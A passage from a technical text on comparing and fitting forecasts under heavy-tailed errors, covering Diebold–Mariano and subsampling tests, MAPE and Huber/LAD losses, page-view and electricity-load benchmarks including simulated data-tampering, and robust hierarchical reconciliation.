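When α is below 2, the expected difference in squared error is infinite and favours the autoregression, but the test may not detect it. A single shock that dominates the record inflates both d̄ and σ̂, so the statistic is about 1.3 before adjusting for correlation over time. In simulations, Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen (2026), *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing*, found that the test rejects less than 5% of the time at any sample size when the differences have no mean.

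The opposite error occurs when the differences have a mean but infinite variance, and most of the extreme ones have the same sign. Frederiksen and colleagues simulated differences with a true mean of zero, so a 5% test should reject 5% of the time. The table gives the actual rejection rates for 10,000 observations. In the skewed case, 90% of the extreme differences are positive.

| Tail index of the differences | Diebold–Mariano, symmetric | Diebold–Mariano, skewed | Subsampling, skewed |
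|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3.5% | 71.0% | 31.2% |
| 1.3 | 4.2% | 34.3% | 8.1% |
| 1.5 | 5.0% | 16.2% | 5.6% |
| 1.7 | 6.0% | 9.3% | 4.8% |
| 1.9 | 6.3% | 6.2% | 3.6% |

More data hardly improves the Diebold–Mariano test. At a tail index of 1.1 with skewed loss differences, it still rejects the null hypothesis of equal forecast accuracy 70.6% of the time with 100,000 observations.

The cause is the same as for the t-statistic with skewed errors. Here it favours a forecast that is usually slightly better but occasionally fails disastrously, even if both forecasts have the same expected loss.

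### Subsampling and its limits

The subsampling test in the last column of the table replaces ±1.96 with cutoffs from the data:

1. Compute T = Σdₜ / √(Σdₜ²) for the whole test period.
2. Compute the same ratio for every block of b consecutive observations, where b is about 1.5√n.
3. Reject equal accuracy if T lies outside the middle 95% of the block values.

Each block has 47 observations when the sample has 1,000. The method works without knowing α. It is also valid when the variance is finite, and Frederiksen and colleagues find that its power in that case is broadly similar to that of the usual test. It is unreliable near a tail index of 1, where it rejected a true hypothesis 50% of the time with 1,000 skewed observations. If the differences have no mean, T stops growing with the sample size, just as the usual statistic does. Frederiksen and colleagues propose multiplying T by the average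 absolute difference, which grows without limit in that case.

Frederiksen and colleagues also compared forecasts of the 0.05-quantile of daily changes in the won–dollar exchange rate from 2000 to 2025. Using the Diebold–Mariano test, they found one volatility model significantly better than all nine competitors, but when they used subsampling, they could not reject equal accuracy between that model and any of three simple methods that take the quantile from a rolling window of past days.

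Their explanation is that the differences have a tail index of about 1.5 and are skewed, with about 86% of the extremes going against the 500-day window. But by their own theory, such skewness pushes the statistic in the window's favour when the forecasts are equally accurate, and the observed value of 3.76 was against it. Persistence is a likelier reason. After a turbulent period, forecasts from a 500-day window stay too cautious for months, which produces long runs of differences with the same sign, but the paper's variance estimate allows for correlation over only 20 days.

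Extreme quantiles are also hard to compare, even with light tails. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) considers intervals that the outcome rarely leaves. If there are no misses in the test period, the score difference depends only on the widths, so the narrower interval scores better. With a miss probability of p and n independent observations, the chance of no misses is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 61% for p = 0.001 and 500 days. The paper proves that the Diebold–Mariano test finds the narrower interval better at least this often, even when it is not. No valid test can do much better than guessing when the expected number of misses is so small.

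### A scoring procedure

A safer comparison uses several scores and several test periods:

1. Score each forecast with the loss that matches its target, such as absolute error for a median.
2. Report the other scores for every method too.
3. Repeat the calculation without the dates that have the largest errors.
4. Repeat the whole comparison on successive test windows, refitting the models before each one.

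The first step rules out some popular scores. Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each absolute error by the actual value, so it penalises forecasts that are too high much more than forecasts that are too low. For the lognormal distribution used earlier, with median 1 and mean 3.08, the forecast that minimises MAPE is only 0.105. MAPE is reasonable for a quantity that stays far from zero, such as a city's electricity demand, but not for sales of slow-selling products.

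The third step shows how much the ranking depends on a few events. For the seven numbers 8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12 and 100, the total squared error is 6,953 for the mean and 8,110 for the median. Without the 100, it is 1,002 for the same mean forecast and 10 for the median. Whether the 100 matters depends on whether it was a real sale or a typing error, which the forecaster has to judge. The forecaster must drop the same dates for every method, because dropping each method's own worst errors favours the method that fails most often. The trimmed score shouldn't replace the full one, because if the spikes are mostly upward, removing them favours low forecasts.

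Rolling windows show whether one method wins regularly or won once by a large margin. If two methods were equally likely to win each of 12 independent windows, one or the other would win at least 10 about 4% of the time. This calculation works for any α, but it ignores how much a method loses when it fails, so anyone who bears the consequences of those failures also needs the average loss.

Choices such as the Huber threshold need data separate from those used to fit the models and test the forecasts. In *Forecasting Multivariate Time Series under Predictive Heterogeneity*, Ma, López-Oriona and colleagues (2026) split their traffic records by date into three parts. They fit models on the first, make choices on the second and use the third only once. They standardise every series with the mean and standard deviation of its first part, so their Huber threshold of 1 equals one standard deviation.

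### Wikipedia page views

In the TailedTS benchmark, Chen and colleagues compared five losses for linear autoregressions that forecast hourly page views one step ahead. They split January 2024 into 17 days for fitting, 7 for choosing settings and 7 for testing, and grouped pages by total views that month. The table gives the test RMSE.

| Loss | 100–1,000 views | 1,000–10,000 views | 10,000–100,000 views |
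|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 2.39 | 37.06 | 1,163 |
| Absolute | 2.53 | 10.91 | 142 |
| Huber, δ = 1 | 2.31 | 10.35 | 140 |
| Quantile, τ = 0.3 | 2.64 | 10.76 | 132 |
| \|error\|^0.5 | 2.32 | 10.03 | 129 |

On the busiest pages, least squares has eight times the RMSE of LAD, even though it minimises squared error on the training data. With a long, stable record and finite variance, no other linear forecast from the same lags would have a much lower RMSE on new data. Such a large gap therefore means that the least-squares coefficients fitted to the training weeks did not generalise to the test week. The gap is not evidence that the median is a better target than the mean.

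The gap must come at least partly from the forecasts themselves, because a spike in the test week's actual values would have hurt both methods about equally. The two sets of forecasts must differ by at least 1,163 − 142 = 1,021 views an hour in root-mean-square terms. These pages average between 13 and 134 views an hour, so some of the least-squares forecasts must have been far from any plausible value. We can't tell from the RMSE whether this happened on many pages or only a few.

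Heavy tails may not be the only cause. The paper doesn't specify how many lags these models use or whether pages share coefficients. If each page had its own model with 168 lags, 17 days would give only 240 equations for 168 coefficients, and least squares would overfit even with Gaussian noise. A least-squares fit with a penalty on large coefficients would have been a useful comparison.

On the quietest pages, least squares beats LAD. These pages average about one view an hour or less, so the median is often well below the mean, and RMSE favors forecasts of the mean. Huber loss does better than both, but it improves on least squares by only 3%.

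The Huber threshold of 1 is in raw page views. This is reasonable for the quietest pages, but on the busiest ones it makes Huber loss almost the same as absolute loss, which fits the results of 140 and 142. A threshold scaled to each page's errors might have done better.

Chen and colleagues also report MAPE, which ranges from 1.01 to 4.68 (101% to 468%) across the five methods. By this measure, all five do worse than forecasting zero every hour, which would score at most 100%. About 24% of the hourly values in the dataset are zero, which makes the percentage error undefined, and Chen and colleagues don't explain how they handled these hours.

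The same five losses gave mixed results on four other datasets. The table shows the RMSE for three of them.

| Data | Squared | Absolute | Huber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 230.8 | 220.2 | 220.3 |
| San Francisco traffic | 0.0168 | 0.0179 | 0.0175 |
| Air quality | 11.35 | 10.64 | 10.63 |
| Weather | 4.079 | 4.253 | 4.108 |

Least squares has the lowest RMSE of all five methods on the weather data and beats LAD on traffic, while LAD beats it on electricity and air quality. These gaps are all between 4% and 7%. By MAPE, LAD beats least squares on all four datasets. Quantile loss with τ = 0.3 has the lowest MAPE on traffic and weather, as expected, because MAPE favors low forecasts. Chen and colleagues chose τ on the validation data as if it were a tuning setting, but changing τ changes which quantile the model forecasts.

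The Wikipedia comparison uses only one test week and has no error bars. Differences of a few per cent could easily reverse in another week, though a factor of eight is less likely to. The dataset covers all of 2024, so the test would be straightforward to repeat in the other eleven months. Pages are also grouped using views from the test week, so a spike that week can move a page into a busier group. The groups exclude pages with more than 100,000 views in the month, where spikes are probably largest.

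### Electricity demand under data attacks

In *Benchmarking robustness of load forecasting models under data integrity attacks*, Luo, Hong and Fang (2018) tested how well forecasts of electricity demand, or load, hold up when hackers alter a power company's records. They simulated the attacks by multiplying randomly chosen past loads by random factors, then forecast a year ahead with linear regression, a neural network, fuzzy regression and support vector regression. Support vector regression ignores errors below a tolerance and penalises larger ones in proportion to their size, so its loss is close to absolute loss. It was the most robust of the four, with linear regression close behind, but all four failed under large attacks.

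A follow-up by the same authors added LAD to the comparison, and it did better than all four models and two versions of reweighted least squares. Hong recalls that they found no ready-made software for a LAD model with hundreds of coefficients, so they wrote it as a linear programme.

*A robust support vector regression model for electric load forecasting* (Luo, Hong and colleagues, 2022) has the most detailed results. They fitted models to two years of hourly loads from a public forecasting competition and tested them on the following year, which they left unaltered. In the attack shown below, they changed a random share of the training loads by random percentages, with a mean of +50% and a standard deviation of 50 percentage points. The table gives the MAPE, averaged over ten random attacks.

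| Share of loads attacked | Least squares | Reweighted least squares | LAD | Support vector | Weighted support vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 5.3% | 5.3% | 6.3% | 5.4% |
| 40% | 17.4% | 5.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 22.7% | 10.4% | 6.0% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 60% | 27.4% | 21.9% | 10.4% | 12.9% | 5.8% |
| 70% | 32.5% | 29.2% | 20.6% | 19.8% | 9.6% |
| 80% | 37.2% | 35.3% | 31.2% | 28.7% | 19.3% |
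| 90% | 42.0% | 41.0% | 39.6% | 37.3% | 32.1% |

Simple arithmetic predicts most of the least-squares and LAD columns. Least squares follows the mean, so an attack that raises 70% of the loads by an average of 50% should make its forecasts about 35% too high. The measured error is 32.5%.

LAD estimates the median. When 70% of the loads are attacked, the lower half of the data consists of the 30% that are genuine, which are near the true level, and another 20% from the attacked loads with the smallest increases (the lowest 29% of that group). Those increases are below about 22%, so the forecast should be about 22% too high. The measured error is 20.6%.

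LAD's error therefore depends much more on how many loads the attack raises than on how far it raises them. An attack on 40% of the loads raises only about 34% of all loads, because some of the random changes are negative. Keeping the share at 70% and the mean at +50% but tripling the standard deviation to 150 points reduces LAD's error from 20.6% to 6.8%, because more of the changes are negative and the attack raises fewer than half of all loads. The least squares error stays at about 32%.

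LAD also benefits from the design of the test. The models forecast from the calendar and the temperature, which the attacks don't alter, so the inputs contain no false values. If a model used yesterday's load as an input, an attacker could create high-leverage points, and LAD would lose much of its protection. The attacks are also random, whereas a real attacker could target the hottest afternoons.

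The weighted support vector model starts from a LAD fit and uses its residuals to give suspicious observations less weight. It does much better than LAD once the attack covers 60% of the data, because the genuine loads still form a tight cluster while the attacked ones are scattered. An attacker who raised every chosen load by the same percentage would create a second tight cluster, which would be harder to tell from the real one.

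Without an attack, the robust methods are almost as accurate here as least squares. Across 18 mostly residential zones, the average error is 7.00% for least squares and 7.02% for LAD. The robust methods do clearly worse in Zone 9, where the error is 139% for least squares, 153% for LAD and 164% for reweighted least squares. However, the weather and calendar explain so little of that zone's demand that none of the forecasts is usable.

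Other studies of attacks broadly agree. Jiao, Tang and colleagues adapted Huber's method to load forecasting, and their version did better than the classic method in a large simulation. *Robustness of short term wind power forecasting* tested six models on wind data and found none that stayed accurate under very strong attacks.

Robust fitting can also help when nobody has tampered with the data. Kristensen (2012), in *Factor-Based Forecasting in the Presence of Outliers*, used LAD to extract the common movements in a large set of US economic series without removing outliers first. In many cases this gave better forecasts than using the least-squares equivalent, principal components, on data cleaned of outliers.

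### Forecasts that have to add up

A company may forecast sales separately for each shop, each region and the whole country. The shop forecasts then rarely add up to the regional ones. Reconciliation adjusts all the forecasts until they do. The standard method minimizes the sum of squared adjustments, weighted by how accurate each forecast usually is, so one bad forecast can make the good ones less accurate.

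Suppose two regions have two shops each, and every shop will sell 10 units. All the forecasts are right except the one for region 1, which is 80 instead of 20. With equal weights, the reconciled forecasts are:

| Series | Original forecast | Least squares | LAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 40 | 57.1 | 40 |
| Region 1 | 80 | 48.6 | 20 |
| Region 2 | 20 | 8.6 | 20 |
| Each shop in region 1 | 10 | 24.3 | 10 |
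| Each shop in region 2 | 10 | 4.3 | 10 |

Least squares spreads the error over every shop, including those in the other region. LAD corrects only the region 1 forecast, for a total absolute adjustment of 60. Leaving region 1 at 80 would require raising the shop forecasts by a combined 60 and the national forecast by another 60, for a total of 120.

LAD can do this only if the wrong forecast can be identified from the others. If one shop's forecast is 70 instead of 10, and all forecasts have equal weights, lowering it by 60 adds the same amount to the loss as lowering the neighbouring shop's forecast by 60. Minimizing the loss therefore does not favour the right correction.

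*Robust optimal reconciliation for hierarchical time series forecasting with M-estimation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that works with any convex loss, including absolute and Huber loss. It was tested on 1,000 simulated hierarchies for each setting, with 180 observations used to make the forecasts and 12 to test them. Absolute loss with equal weights often did best for forecasts several steps ahead, and it conveniently doesn't require estimating how the forecast errors of different series are related. When there were no outliers, the robust versions lost little accuracy. The method also worked well on Australian tourism data.

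Wang and colleagues measure accuracy by a single RMSE over all series. National totals are much larger than sales in a single shop, so their errors dominate the score. A method could improve the score while making many shop forecasts worse, so a company that uses the forecasts to stock its shops should score each level separately.
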